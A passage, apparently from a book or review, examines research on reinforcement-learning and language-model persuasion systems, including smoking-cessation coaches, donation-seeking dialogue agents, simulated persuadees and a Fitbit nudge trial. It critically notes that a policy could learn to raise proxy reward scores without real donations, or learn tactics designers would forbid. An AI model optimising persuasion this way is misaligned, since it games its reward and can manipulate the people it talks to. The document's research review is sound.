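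*Addressing people's current and future states in a reinforcement learning algorithm* (Albers, Neerincx and Brinkman, 2022) describes the first experiment, which collected 671 people's responses to 2,366 persuasive messages. All of them smoked daily and were thinking about quitting or preparing to. They chatted by text with a coach called Sam, in sessions of five to eight minutes a few days apart. Each time, Sam proposed a short activity to do before the next session, such as listing and ranking their reasons for quitting. The activities prepared people to quit but didn't ask them to quit yet. Half of the 24 activities were about exercise, because being more active may make quitting easier. Sam picked the activity at random, so the policy determined only how Sam tried to persuade the user to do it.

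### Sam's five options

Suppose Sam asks Ben, a daily smoker, to list his reasons for quitting. Sam can then do one of five things:

- *Authority:* tell Ben that experts recommend the activity, and ask which other experts he respects would agree.
- *Consensus:* tell him that people like him support it, and ask how people in his situation would agree.
- *Commitment:* point out that the activity fits his decision to quit, and ask in what way it does.
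- *Action planning:* ask him to write a plan such as "If I have finished dinner, then I will write my list."
- *No persuasion:* add nothing.

Authority, consensus and commitment come from the psychologist Robert Cialdini's list of influence techniques. The researchers added the questions to make people think about the message, because attitudes formed this way, through the "central route", last longer. The "no persuasion" option still included some persuasion, because every activity's description gave a reason for doing it, but it let Sam avoid trying to persuade Ben any further.

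### What the coach knew and what it was rewarded for

Before choosing, Sam asked ten questions. Most came from a questionnaire based on the COM-B model, a theory in which capability, opportunity and motivation together determine behaviour. Sam might ask Ben how well he knows why the activity is important, how much he feels part of a group that does such things, or how much he wants to do it. The researchers reduced each answer to "at or above average" or "below average" and kept the three questions that best separated high rewards from low ones, which gave eight possible combinations of answers, or states.

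Sam treated these answers as accurate, so the model is an ordinary Markov decision process. It has no belief state and does not allow for an answer that misrepresents what Ben thinks.

At the next session, Ben rated the effort he had put into the activity from 0 to 10. The researchers converted this rating into a reward of 0 for average effort, 1 for maximum effort and −1 for no effort. With an average of 5.5, an effort of 8 gives a reward of 0.56 and an effort of 3 gives −0.45. Effort is closer to behaviour than intention is, but it is self-reported, and someone can work hard on a list of reasons and still keep smoking. Albers and colleagues considered rewarding abstinence itself, but it can take months or years to observe, and events such as a cancer diagnosis also affect it.

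### Four ways to choose a message

Everyone got random persuasion in the first two sessions. The researchers then assigned people to four groups, each with a more elaborate way of choosing than the one before:

1. *Average success.* Sam used whatever had led to the most effort overall, which was commitment.
2. *Current state.* Sam used whatever had led to the most effort among people in Ben's state. In three of the eight states, that was no persuasion.
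3. *Future states.* Sam also considered which state each option would probably leave Ben in. Albers and colleagues give the example of a woman without running shoes. Telling her how to buy a pair won't get her running this week, but it will make later encouragement more effective.
4. *Similarity.* Sam also gave more weight to data from people who resembled Ben in personality and in how ready they were to exercise more. Suppose two earlier users in Ben's state received a commitment message and earned rewards of 0.5 and −0.1. Their plain average is 0.20. If their similarity to Ben is 0.9 and 0.3, the weighted average is 0.35.

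The researchers built the policies from the responses of the first 516 people to finish session 2 and did not update the policies afterwards. Eight states and five options make 40 combinations, so each averaged about 13 responses. Sam therefore learned from conversations only in a limited sense. Ben's answers in session 4 could change which part of the policy applied to him, but not the policy itself.

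### How the value of a future state enters the choice

To take future states into account, the researchers gave every option *a* in every state *s* a long-run value, *Q*:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *R*(*s*, *a*) + *γ* × Σ *T*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) × (highest *Q* in *s*′)

As in the Italian model, *R* is the reward, *T* the transition probability and *γ* the discount factor, here 0.85. The researchers estimated *R* by averaging and *T* by counting. They then applied the formula to every state repeatedly until the values settled, a procedure called *value iteration*.

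*Persuading to Prepare for Quitting Smoking with a Virtual Coach* (Albers, Neerincx and Brinkman, 2023), a later paper on the same data, gives figures for a rough example of one step. People in the best state, who gave above-average answers to all three questions, had an average reward of 0.25 and an 80 per cent chance of still being there next time under the best policy. People in the worst state had an average reward of −0.52 and a 41 per cent chance of staying. For simplicity, the example assumes that everyone who leaves either state moves to one with a value of 0.

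The first estimate of each state's value is simply its reward. One update gives:

- Best state: 0.25 + 0.85 × 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.42
- Worst state: −0.52 + 0.85 × 0.41 × (−0.52) = −0.70

After many updates, the values of the best and worst states settle at about 0.78 and −0.80, a difference of 1.58. Suppose one option raises Ben's chance of going from the worst state to the best by ten percentage points compared with another. That increase is worth 0.1 × 0.85 × 1.58, or about 0.13, so Sam should prefer this option even if Ben puts up to 0.7 points less effort into today's activity.

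This reasoning depends on states being lasting conditions of the person. But Sam asked about the activity it had just proposed, which changed every time. Ben may want to list his reasons on Monday but not want to watch a video about exercise on Thursday. The data would then show a move to a worse state even though Ben hadn't changed. Because Sam chose both the activities and the early messages at random, the changing activities shouldn't favour any one option, but they make real changes harder to detect.

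### What did each addition gain?

| How Sam chose | Effort after random messages | Effort after chosen messages | Effort at the last report | Change in motivation rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average success | 5.52 | 5.54 | 5.59 | +0.19 |
| + current state | 5.37 | 5.33 | 5.46 | +0.40 |
| + future states | 5.44 | 5.60 | 5.88 | +0.65 |
| + similarity | 5.29 | 5.20 | 5.11 | +0.41 |

The second and third columns each average two reports. For the last column, people rated from −10 to 10 how the previous two conversations had affected their motivation.

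Taking the current state into account did not increase effort. Adding future states produced the most effort, but its lead over the fixed commitment message at the last report was 0.29 points, or 0.10 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Each group had about 130 people by then, and the researchers would have needed about 1,600 per group to reliably detect a difference that small.

Albers and colleagues estimated the probability that more elaborate methods brought larger gains, where 50 per cent would mean no evidence either way. The probability was 39 per cent for effort and 67 per cent for motivation. It was 70 per cent that effort grew more with the more elaborate methods between the two sessions in which the policies were active. A policy that plans ahead should show this pattern, since it gives up some effort now for more later. Effort in the future-states group was 5.32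 after the first chosen message and 5.88 after the second. But two messages are a short test of long-term planning. The coach chose a third in session 5, but the study ended before participants reported how much effort they made after it.

Among people who found the activities interesting and relevant, the probability that elaborate methods produced more growth between those two sessions was 96 per cent, the most favourable figure. But for the same people, the probability of a larger gain over the random sessions was only 20 per cent. The researchers also asked about involvement only after the last session, so the answers may partly have reflected how the coaching had gone.

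Weighting by similarity seems to have done harm. At the last report, the similarity-weighted group was 0.77 points below the future-states group. A gap this large would arise by chance about 4 per cent of the time, but it is the largest of six possible comparisons between the groups. A plausible explanation is that personality has little effect on how people respond to these messages, so the weighting mostly reduced the amount of useful data behind each estimate.

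Albers and colleagues suggest another reason the elaborate policies disappointed. All the training data came from the start of the study, when people were curious about Sam. Some had lost interest by session 3, so a policy fitted closely to the early responses may have suited them worse than a simple one.

### From smoking to exercise

If a policy learned from smoking activities also worked for exercise, designers could reuse data. The researchers tested this by computing policies from all the data, only the smoking activities, and only the exercise activities. They measured agreement between policies with *Cohen's kappa*, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for identical choices. Kappa was 0.26 to 0.36 between the policies based on all the data and the smoking policies, and 0.29 to 0.49 between those based on all the data and the exercise policies.

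Even these low figures are too high, because half of "all the data" came from the activity type it was compared with. Comparing smoking directly with exercise would probably show less agreement.

Policies for the same type of activity also disagreed. The researchers repeatedly drew 1,000 of the 1,175 smoking responses and computed a policy from each draw. Agreement between these policies was only 0.42 to 0.56, although any two draws shared at least 825 responses if no response was repeated within a draw. Much of the apparent difference between the smoking and exercise policies may therefore be noise.

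Unstable choices matter less if the options are about equally good. The researchers estimated that choosing on the basis of 516 responses instead of all 2,366 lowered long-run value by only 0.08, out of a maximum of about 6.7. That would fit the small differences between the four groups. If commitment and consensus work about equally well on Ben, using more data or a better algorithm to choose between them will make little difference.

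### Which information predicts effort?

The 2023 paper asks what a coach needs to know about people. For each participant, the researchers predicted the reward from everyone else's data and measured how far off the prediction was:

| Information used | Average error |
|---|---|
| None (the overall average) | 0.47 |
| Persuasion type | 0.46 |
| Persuasion type and fixed characteristics | 0.45 |
| Persuasion type and characteristics including involvement | 0.43 |
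| Persuasion type and state | 0.41 |
| Persuasion type, state and similarity in involvement | 0.39 |

The researchers selected three fixed characteristics from 31, including conscientiousness and smoking status. These characteristics predicted effort clearly less well than three questions about the current activity. This is plausible because whether Ben wants to write his list tonight bears more directly on whether he will write it than his personality does.

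According to Albers and colleagues, user characteristics help only in combination with states. The evidence even for this is weak. The drop from 0.41 to 0.39 was within the margin of error, and it was the best result from 68 ways of measuring similarity. That result also relied on involvement, which a coach can't measure until it has proposed activities.

Knowing which message people got reduced the error in predicting their effort by only 0.01. Adding the state reduced it by another 0.05, but mostly because people who want to do an activity put more effort into it whatever Sam says. As with the Italian networks, predicting effort well isn't enough to choose which message to send.

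A person's state also helped to predict their later state. People in the best state usually stayed there, as did people in two of the poor states. In a simulation that began with equal numbers of people in all eight states, 63 per cent were in the best state after 20 rounds of the best policy, and 7 per cent were in the worst.

The researchers then simulated 100 rounds, starting from the states that real participants had reported in their first session. The average reward was 0.17 under the best policy, 0.02 if Sam used all five options equally often, and −0.13 under the worst policy. The gap between the best policy and equal use of the options corresponds to roughly 0.7 points of effort, more than twice the future-states group's advantage over the fixed message in the real experiment.

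There are two reasons to discount this gap. First, 100 rounds at two days per session would take more than six months, and nobody in the study had more than five sessions. In the simulation, a message works as well the fiftieth time as the first, but Ben may tire of hearing what experts recommend. Second, the researchers tested the policy on the same data they used to create it. With about 59 responses per combination, the top-scoring of five equally good options would look about 0.08 better than the average by luck alone, or around half of the gap.

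The choice of questions was no more stable than the choice of messages. With 516 responses, the method for the future-states group selected three questions: whether people thought the activity was a good idea, whether they thought they could do it, and whether they knew why it was important. With all 2,366 responses and a slightly shorter list of candidates, it selected three different ones: whether people wanted to do the activity, whether they needed to do it, and whether they had something to remind them.

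### Choosing the activity instead of the message

One result from the 2022 experiment suggests that Ben's effort depends more on which activity Sam asks him to do than on how Sam asks. After the first message chosen by a policy, the average effort of the four groups differed by at most 0.29 points. In the group with the highest effort, people who found the activities involving put in 2.84 points more than people who didn't. Some of that difference may arise because people who work hard on an activity come to find it interesting.

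Albers, Neerincx and Brinkman (2025), in *Reinforcement learning for proposing smoking cessation activities that build competencies*, therefore designed a coach that selects the activity. This choice is difficult because experts and smokers may disagree about which activities are useful. Experts think exercise helps people quit, but if Ben doesn't believe it, he will probably put little effort into planning a running route. But if the coach proposes only activities Ben likes, he may never learn things he needs.

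To find out what experts and smokers each believed, the researchers used a *repertory grid*. They showed participants three activities at a time and asked how two of them were alike but differed from the third in the competencies they build. Participants labelled the difference, then rated all 44 activities on it. A statistical analysis grouped similar ratings. The answers from four experts yielded six competencies: practical skills, a clear future identity, motivation, knowledge, insight into one's strengths, and insight into one's weaknesses. The answers from 76 smokers yielded nine, including self-efficacy, awareness of smoking patterns, and the belief that physical activity helps people quit.

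The experts' view determined what counted as success, and the smokers' view helped to predict effort. After each activity, the model raised Ben's level of each expert competency by the following amount, up to a maximum of 1:

increase = effort × the activity's contribution to the competency

Suppose an activity contributes 0.8 to practical skills and Ben puts in 0.5 effort on a scale from 0 to 1. His skills increase by 0.4, which the model rounds to 0.33 because it allows only four levels. If Ben's practical skills are already at 1, the same activity earns no reward for them, so the coach should propose something else.

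The researchers also wrote nine *persuasive activities*, each meant to convince smokers that one of the nine competencies is useful. These activities don't build competencies themselves, so they could help Ben only later, if he then put more effort into something he used to think pointless.

A coach called Mel gave randomly chosen activities to smokers in up to five sessions, which produced 1,710 usable responses from 542 people. The full model has 32,768 states, but only eight combinations of answers had to be learned from data: whether Ben values self-efficacy, whether he thinks exercise helps, and how much energy he has. The formula supplies the rest. The researchers then simulated 1,000 smokers and calculated how much of the total possible competency they built in five activities:

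| What the coach considered | Competencies built |
|---|---|
| Nothing (random activities) | 54% |
| Only the smoker's current beliefs and energy | 56% |
| Only current competencies | 76% |
| Current competencies, beliefs and energy | 89% |
| The same, plus future competencies | 90% |
| The same, plus future beliefs and energy | 91% |

Combining the two views clearly helped in the simulation, but planning ahead, the main reason for using full reinforcement learning, added only two points. A simpler method that picks the best activity for the current session would do nearly as well.

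None of the learned policies chose a persuasive activity. People's belief in the relevant competency rose by between 0.17 and 1.39 points on a scale from −10 to 10 after these activities, but most of these increases were too small to justify using a session. Even these figures may be too high, because the researchers compared beliefs before and after without subtracting any change among people who had done something else. Albers and colleagues conclude that a coach may do better to look for effective activities that people already find useful than to try to change their minds.

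Nobody tested whether any smoker had gained a competency. The 91 per cent figure comes from a simulation that calculated gains from four experts' ratings and smokers' reported effort, using the same formula the policy had learned to maximise. Much of the improvement over random activities also comes from tracking what the smoker has already covered. An expert could probably achieve some of that improvement with a fixed list of five complementary activities, but the simulation did not include such a list for comparison.

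Eight weeks after the last session, participants reported smoking less, by about one step on an eight-step scale. This result can't support the learned policy, because the activities were chosen at random and the policy had not yet been used. The study also had no control group, and only 245 of the 682 people who started were still responding.

### Compared with learning from one experiment

Repeated conversations provide more data about each person. In the first study, 671 people gave 2,366 responses, whereas the Italian 2022 study measured one change in intention for each of 545 people. Unlike the Italian data, the Delft data also record sequences of messages, such as a commitment message after an authority message, and the state people were in after each message.

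However, the Delft model is much cruder. It distinguishes eight kinds of people, while the Italian meat study distinguished 6,561. Using so few seems wise, given how unstable even the eight-state policies were. Albers (2025) extends the approach to deciding who gets feedback from a human coach in the doctoral thesis *Psychology-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Situated Virtual Coaching in Smoking Cessation*, and warns that some combinations of state and action still had few responses.

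A coach that holds repeated conversations may also ask more questions. The Italian chatbot asks its three to six questions only once. A coach using one of Sam's state-based policies would ask three in every session, or 15 over five sessions, to notice if Ben has lost confidence since Monday. People who tire of questions may stop using the app, and this risk is probably greater than it was in the studies, which paid participants to complete the sessions. Albers suggests letting the coach choose which questions are worth asking each time, as the Italian chatbot does within a single conversation.

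Neither group's coach kept learning while people used it. Albers proposes starting with a policy based on everybody's data and gradually giving more weight to each person's own responses. That would suit long programmes better than short ones. In five sessions, Sam could try each of its five options on Ben only once, and one good evening after an authority message would be weak evidence that authority works on him. Like the tree search, a coach that keeps learning must sometimes try options it doesn't currently rate as best, so Ben would occasionally get a message that the coach expects to work less well, to help it choose better for him or someone else later.

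## How are persuasive policies built with language models and simulated users?

Even the rough policies for Sam, the quit-smoking coach, required responses from hundreds of people. A coach that chooses among dozens of tactics at every turn of an open conversation would need far more data, so researchers train such policies on simulated users. These simulated users have to reply in conversation, whereas the Italian group's only answered questionnaires.

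### Selling cameras to a simulated customer

*Reinforcement Learning of Cooperative Persuasive Dialogue Policies using Framing* (Hiraoka, Neubig and colleagues, 2014) describes an early simulator of this kind, built from 34 role-played sales conversations. In each, a salesperson tried to sell camera A to a customer who could choose among five cameras. The simulated customer was a dynamic Bayesian network that predicted the type of remark the customer would make next, such as a question or an answer. It also predicted whether the customer now believed that a camera had the feature they cared about most, such as a low price.

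"Framing" here meant using emotionally charged words to praise or criticise a camera, such as calling it a bargain. This differs from the four frames for health messages. The equivalent for Anna would be calling a lentil stew delicious, whatever the message said about her heart.

The program had 13 possible actions, including asking a question and praising camera A. Its reward was the average of three scores: how satisfied the customer was, whether they would buy camera A, and how much the conversation resembled human sales talk. The researchers trained one policy with framing and one without, each on 10,000 simulated conversations, and compared both with random choices.

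With the simulated customer, both trained policies earned more reward than random choices. With 13 real people, only the policy with framing did, and it performed about as well as a human choosing the actions. The policy without framing persuaded far fewer people than the simulator had predicted, while the policy with framing persuaded more than predicted. The simulator also overestimated how satisfied people would be.

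The test was small, the participants were only pretending to buy a camera, and a hidden experimenter chose the program's sentences. The policy without framing was also at a disadvantage because it couldn't praise any camera. Still, the experiment shows that a policy can succeed with simulated users and fail with people.

### Why so many systems ask for donations

Many later systems learn from a set of conversations about charity. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2019) collected these for *Persuasion for Good* by pairing online workers and asking one in each pair to persuade the other to give part of their pay to Save the Children. The person being persuaded (the *persuadee*) donated in 54 per cent of the 1,017 conversations.

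The researchers labelled each sentence in 300 of the conversations. Ten of the labels are persuasion strategies. Seven are appeals, such as citing the charity's record, telling a sad story, promising to donate too, or starting with a small request (the "foot in the door"). The other three are kinds of question, such as asking whether the persuadee has given to charity before.

The dataset is useful because it is public and combines the exact words of each conversation with the persuadee's personality, values and donation. The outcome is also known at once, whereas a change of diet would take time to observe. Wang and colleagues chose donations because the task is relatively simple and benefits children, and they suggest exercise as a later application.

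Even in this simple task, people often didn't do what they said they would. Of the 236 persuadees in the labelled conversations who agreed to donate, 88 gave nothing and 22 gave less than they had promised. The article reports these as 43 and 11 per cent, which would imply a total closer to 205, but with either total, more than a third gave nothing.

The conversations are less useful for learning which strategies work, because the persuaders chose which ones to use. Only practical information about how to donate had a clear overall link with donating, and Wang and colleagues point out that people who had already decided to give may have asked for it. A policy trained on these conversations could therefore learn to give this information to people who don't intend to donate.

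### A fundraiser that estimates personality

Zeng, Legaspi and Ikeda (2026), in *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation*, used these conversations to build an automated fundraiser. At each turn, it goes through five steps:

1. It represents the state as 465 numbers. Of these, 384 summarise the conversation so far and 81 are an estimate of the persuadee's personality, which a small neural network updates after each exchange.
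2. Another neural network estimates the long-run reward of 27 strategies, including simple ones such as thanking the persuadee, and the program picks the highest.
3. The program looks for a sentence from the human conversations that uses this strategy and fits the context. If no sentence fits well enough, a language model writes one.
4. Mistral 7B, a small language model, replies as the persuadee.
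5. Three further models score the conversation, and their scores provide the reward.

If the persuadee asks a direct question about the charity, the program skips the policy and gives a prepared answer.

The network in the second step separates the value of the situation from the advantage of each strategy:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *V*(*s*) + *A*(*s*, *a*) − average *A* in *s*

The network estimates a conversation's average value separately from how much better or worse each strategy is than average. If the conversation's average value is 0.5 and an emotional appeal is 0.1 better than the average strategy, the appeal's value is 0.6. This separation lets the network learn that a conversation is going well without first trying all 27 strategies. One copy of the network picks the best next strategy and another estimates its value, because with a single copy, the highest of the 27 uncertain estimates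 would tend to be too high by chance.

The reward is:

*r* = 0.4 × agreement + 0.4 × donation − 0.2 × change of mind

Suppose each term runs from 0 to 1. If a persuadee fully agrees and is likely to give half the maximum, the fundraiser's reward is 0.4 + 0.2, or 0.6. If the persuadee also seems certain to back out, the reward falls to 0.4. The penalty is sensible because many of the real persuadees broke their promises.

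The researchers generated 1,000 simulated conversations for training and 240 to test each version. Versions that estimated personality generally earned more reward. The penalty reduced changes of mind and slightly increased donations.

However, these donations and changes of mind are predicted, since a language model has no money to give. When the researchers tested the three scoring models on human conversations, the models explained 15.5 per cent of the variation in donations, 6.3 per cent in changes of mind and 1.5 per cent in agreement. The last figure was not distinguishable from zero, yet agreement has as much weight in the reward as donation. A policy could therefore learn to increase these scores without increasing actual donations.

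The simulated persuadee is also a poor substitute for a real person. In the article's sample conversation, it offers to contribute as soon as the fundraiser compliments it for caring. When the fundraiser asks how much it will give, it switches to the fundraiser's role, asking whether two dollars would feel comfortable and explaining how many children that could feed. The program records this as an offer to donate. The personality estimates are equally doubtful, because the simulated persuadee has no fixed personality for them to match.

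### Learning from conversations that never happened

An earlier method trains the program on altered versions of recorded conversations. In *Causal Discovery and Counterfactual Reasoning to Optimize Persuasive Dialogue Policies*, Zeng, Legaspi and colleagues (2025) first used an algorithm to look for causal links between the two speakers' strategies. It found, for example, that a negative reaction to donating led persuaders to respond with a logical appeal. They then replaced some of the persuaders' lines according to these links and used a neural network to generate how each persuadee might have responded. A policy trained on the altered conversations chose the persuader's lines in new ones.

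A separate model predicted that the new conversations would raise $508.78 in total, compared with $496.15 when the researchers chose the replacement lines at random. The real persuadees had given $477.62. If these totals cover all 997 conversations the researchers kept, the full method's predicted gain is about three cents per person, and the causal links account for just over one cent of that.

Even the three-cent gain may not be real, because it compares predicted donations with actual ones. A model that overestimated donations by 6.5 per cent would produce the whole gain. The causal links also show how persuaders usually respond to reluctance, not which responses work. For example, human fundraisers may habitually give reasons to people who are short of money.

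### When a language model writes the words

Zeng, Legaspi and Ikeda's fundraiser mostly reuses human sentences. If a language model writes every message, the policy can still choose the strategy. The policy in Anna's app could choose to ask about obstacles, and the language model could turn this into a question about her family's dinners. The designer could still inspect the policy but would no longer know exactly what Anna reads. Two messages labelled "gain" might make different claims, one of them false, and the policy would learn only whether "gain" had worked.

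Developers can also train the language model itself to persuade. The survey *The Future of Cognitive Strategy-enhanced Persuasive Dialogue Agents* (2024) describes a donation system with a reward for persuasion, emotion, coherence, avoiding repetition and matching politeness to the strategy. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) included models trained specifically to persuade in its experiments with 76,977 people on 707 political issues.

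The simplest approach has no policy separate from the language model. In *Enhancing Persuasive Dialogue Agents by Synthesizing Cross-Disciplinary Communication Strategies*, Nozue, Nakano and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a list of strategies and told it to analyse the conversation, pick a strategy and write a reply. This system has no reward and doesn't learn from its results, so a designer changes its behaviour by editing the instructions.

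The researchers tested three main versions. The first had no list, the second had the ten strategies from *Persuasion for Good*, and the third had 31 strategies with descriptions, including setting deadlines and making a large request before a smaller one. GPT-4o also played the persuadees, using profiles of 300 real ones, and a smaller model judged whether they had agreed to donate:

| Instructions | Success in Japanese | Success in English |
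|---|---|---|
| No list of strategies | 55% | 44% |
| Ten strategies | 76% | 51% |
| 31 strategies with descriptions | 83% | 60% |

The longer list helped in both languages, but switching from Japanese to English lowered the best version's success rate by 23 percentage points, far more than the longer list added. Because both tests used the same 300 profiles, the gap probably reflects how GPT-4o plays a persuadee in each language rather than a difference in how easily real Japanese and English speakers agree to donate.

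The simulated persuadees also gave in easily. The researchers told 62 of them to start out explicitly unwilling to donate, yet within ten turns the best version persuaded 31 of these in Japanese and 14 in English. The researchers had tried telling the persuadees to resist, but dropped this instruction because it made the replies repetitive.

Human judges preferred the best version's conversations 72.5 per cent of the time and the ten-strategy version's 18.7 per cent. But the judges only read the conversations and were not asked to donate.

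### What happens with real people?

Language models can persuade real people, but it is less clear that personal data makes them better at it. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate political and social issues online. They randomly assigned each participant an issue, a side and an opponent, either another person or OpenAI's GPT-4. Some opponents received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. GPT-4 was simply instructed to use this information astutely and had no trained policy for doing so.

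Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate. When the opponent was GPT-4 with personal data, the odds of greater agreement with the opponent were 81.2 per cent higher than when the opponent was a person without personal data. This means GPT-4 was the more persuasive of the two 64.4 per cent of the time (odds of 1.812 to 1) when they weren't equally persuasive. GPT-4 without personal data and people with personal data were not significantly different in persuasiveness from people without it.

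The original article also reported that GPT-4 did significantly better with personal data than without. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) withdrew that result after the researchers found a calculation error. The corrected advantage in odds is 48.7 per cent, with a confidence interval from −2.9 to 127.6 per cent (p = 0.07). That estimate is too uncertain to show that personal data helps, though it may well do so.

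The debate format may also explain part of GPT-4's advantage. In the other three conditions, people tended to move towards the side they had been told to argue, and GPT-4 may have prevented them from talking themselves into that position. Anna's app wouldn't ask her to argue for eating steak, so this part of the advantage might not carry over.

### When does matching to personality work?

Other experiments on personalised messages have had conflicting results. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) report that a language model's political messages did not become more persuasive when it tailored them to people's demographic attributes. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) found that messages ChatGPT matched to people's psychological profiles were more influential than non-personalised ones, across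 studies with 1,788 participants.

Results may be mixed partly because a language model changes the argument along with the style. Xu, Zhou and Zhao (2026), in *How topic content shapes LLM personality-tailored persuasion*, asked GPT-4 for messages about smartwatches and flu vaccines, aimed at people high or low in openness or conscientiousness. In the first study, with 189 participants, matching messages to personality worked only for conscientiousness and vaccines. The smartwatch message for less open people described health data and payments, while the one for more open people called the watch a timepiece of art and said little about what it does.

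In the second study, with 219 participants, the researchers told GPT-4 to mention the same features in both versions. Matching then worked in nearly every case, with differences of 0.32 to 0.45 standard deviations between people high and low in the trait. In a third study with other topics, it worked in 16 of 18 comparisons.

An app should not necessarily match its messages to personality, however. In the second study, participants overall preferred the down-to-earth vaccine message by 0.41 to 0.43 standard deviations. The more open and less open halves differed by at most 0.45, so if they were about equal in size, each was within about 0.23 of the overall average. Even the more open half would then have preferred the down-to-earth message, though less strongly, so sending it to everyone would have been better than matching.

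The participants also saw both versions side by side, which makes differences in style easy to notice. Anna would see only one.

### Do simulated persuadees react like people?

*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) compares language models with people in an online forum who had said whether a reply changed their view. Both responded to the strongest cues, but the models gave less weight than people did to emotional appeals and more to signs of credibility. People were also more swayed by new information and assertive language, while the models favoured replies that stayed close to the topic and had certain formatting. A policy trained on such models could learn to cite nutritionists to Anna when a story about someone like her would persuade her more.

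The instructions given to a simulated persuadee also affect how easily it is persuaded. All the models became harder to persuade when told to judge an argument as an outside observer rather than play the person reading it, so a designer could change a policy's apparent success rate by rewording the simulator's instructions.

Simulated targets can also be harder to persuade than people. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026), OpenAI's o3 model persuaded human targets more often than chance, using approaches that had failed on a perfectly rational program. Human persuaders also did better with human targets, so people may be easier to persuade. A policy trained on the rational program could fail to learn tactics that work on people, including ones a designer would want to forbid.

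A simulated user can talk realistically without making realistic decisions. In *Enhancing User Engagement in Socially-Driven Dialogue through Interactive LLM Alignments* (2025), annotators tried to tell conversations with a simulator from conversations with people. They labelled 48 per cent as human and 32 per cent as simulated, and couldn't decide on the rest. This tests whether a simulator sounds human, but a simulator that passes could still donate far more often than real people do. A better test would compare simulated decisions with real ones, as *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) does for purchases.

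Another approach separates what the simulated person believes from what they say. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) describes a simulator that splits each message into claims, updates a Bayesian network of beliefs and then puts the new beliefs into words. This combines the Italian group's kind of model with fluent conversation. If the simulated Anna changes her mind, the designer can see which belief changed and check whether the same belief changes in real people.

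### From a donation to a diet

A policy that persuaded real donors might still fail to get Anna to eat less meat. A donor decides once, at the end of a single conversation, to give a small sum that benefits someone else. Anna has to decide again at every dinner, with no one there to persuade her, and the benefit to her own health may be decades away. A persuader's promise to donate too could help win a donation, but it won't help Anna cook for a family that wants steak.

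Parts of the method could still be useful. For example, if the app checked what Anna had eaten, the penalty for a change of mind could become a penalty for plans that she makes on Monday and drops by Thursday. But *Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots* warns against applying effect sizes from debates and political experiments to health, where trials of language-model coaches provide more direct evidence. Xu and colleagues' vaccine messages did concern health, but participants only rated them, and nobody recorded who got vaccinated.

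## Do people act differently when a learned policy chooses the messages?

Suppose Anna installs an app that messages her every day, and two months later she walks 500 more steps a day. A trial in which some people get no messages can show whether such a programme helps. It can show whether a learned policy's choices add anything only if it also gives some people random or fixed messages, and many trials leave this comparison out.

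### Do the programmes help at all?

Digital programmes have a small average effect on what people eat. *Digital Interventions Targeting Healthy and Sustainable Eating Behavior* (Vanwinkelen, Spruyt and Smits, 2026) pooled 52 papers with 24,652 participants, excluding programmes that contacted people only once. The average effect was 0.33 standard deviations, and 0.38 for programmes that aimed to reduce meat-eating. The prediction interval ran from −0.21 to 0.87. If effects follow a bell curve, about one programme in nine would make diets worse or leave them unchanged. Many studies also relied on people's own reports of what they ate, and people who have spent weeks reading about vegetables may report eating more of them than they do.

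*NudgeRank* (2024) describes 84,764 users of a health app who received personalised nudges every day for 12 weeks. They walked 6.17 per cent more than a similar group who received none, although they opened only 13.1 per cent of the nudges. Since nobody received random nudges, we can't tell whether the personalisation mattered.

### The largest test of learned choice

Google's PEARL trial made the comparisons needed to answer this question. In *A Personalized Exercise Assistant using Reinforcement Learning (PEARL)*, Armento Lee, Hegde and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 13,463 American users of Fitbit activity trackers to four groups for 60 days. One group received no nudges. The other three received notifications drawn from the same set of 155 nudges, each addressing a barrier to exercise, such as poor planning or a lack of support from others. One of these three groups got random nudges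 at random times. Another got nudges matched to their survey answers about barriers. For the last group, a reinforcement learning algorithm chose the content and time of day, and adapted its choices over time.

The table shows how many more daily steps the reinforcement learning group gained than each of the others:

| Compared with | Month 1 | Month 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No nudges | 296 | 210 |
| Random nudges | 218 | 147 |
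| Nudges matched to the survey | 238 | 135 |

All three differences were statistically significant in month 1, but in month 2 only the difference between the learned policy and no nudges was. The researchers had made month 2 their main test, with four primary comparisons. None of the four was significant, and they did not include the comparison between the learned policy and no nudges.

The lead of 147 steps over random nudges amounts to about a minute and a half of walking. Its confidence interval runs from roughly −15 to 309, so the learned choice probably helped a little but may not have helped at all. A trial of this size can reliably detect only differences of about 230 steps or more. The researchers would have needed about two and a half times as many people to detect a difference of 147 steps. Armento Lee and colleagues (2026) conclude in the journal version that the adaptive approach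 "outperformed static behavioral rules", but the trial established this only for the first month.

The nudges themselves did little. In month 2, compared with people who got no nudges, people who got random nudges gained 63 more steps and people who got nudges matched to their reported barriers gained 75 more. Neither difference was distinguishable from zero. Matched nudges were also no better than random ones, with a difference of 12 steps. This is discouraging for apps that rely on a questionnaire at the start, although a better rule for using the answers might have done more.

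Even people who received no nudges went from about 5,600 steps a day to 6,050 in the first month. The trial began between February and June, so longer days may have contributed to the increase.

The researchers analysed only 7,711 of the people they had assigned. They excluded anyone whose tracker had recorded 8,000 or more daily steps before the trial, which doesn't bias the comparison because the nudges hadn't begun. But they also excluded people without at least seven days of usable step data in each month, and nudges could affect how long people keep wearing a tracker. The analysis included 59 per cent of the reinforcement learning and survey groups, but only 55 per cent of the group without nudges, so the comparison with no nudges is the most open to bias.

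### Six weeks of messages at work

Researchers at the technology company Fujitsu found a larger benefit with weaker evidence. Hayakawa, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Design of a Personalized Persuasive System Based on Estimated Psychological Traits*, assigned 671 employees of an Asian technology company to three groups. The employees set exercise plans in an app and reported when they had completed them. On weekdays when they had a plan, they got a lunchtime email with a link to a message from OpenAI's GPT-4o. There were six types of message. Two were gain and loss messages about exercise, and the other four compared people with their colleagues:

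- *Contribution* messages told people they were leading their group.
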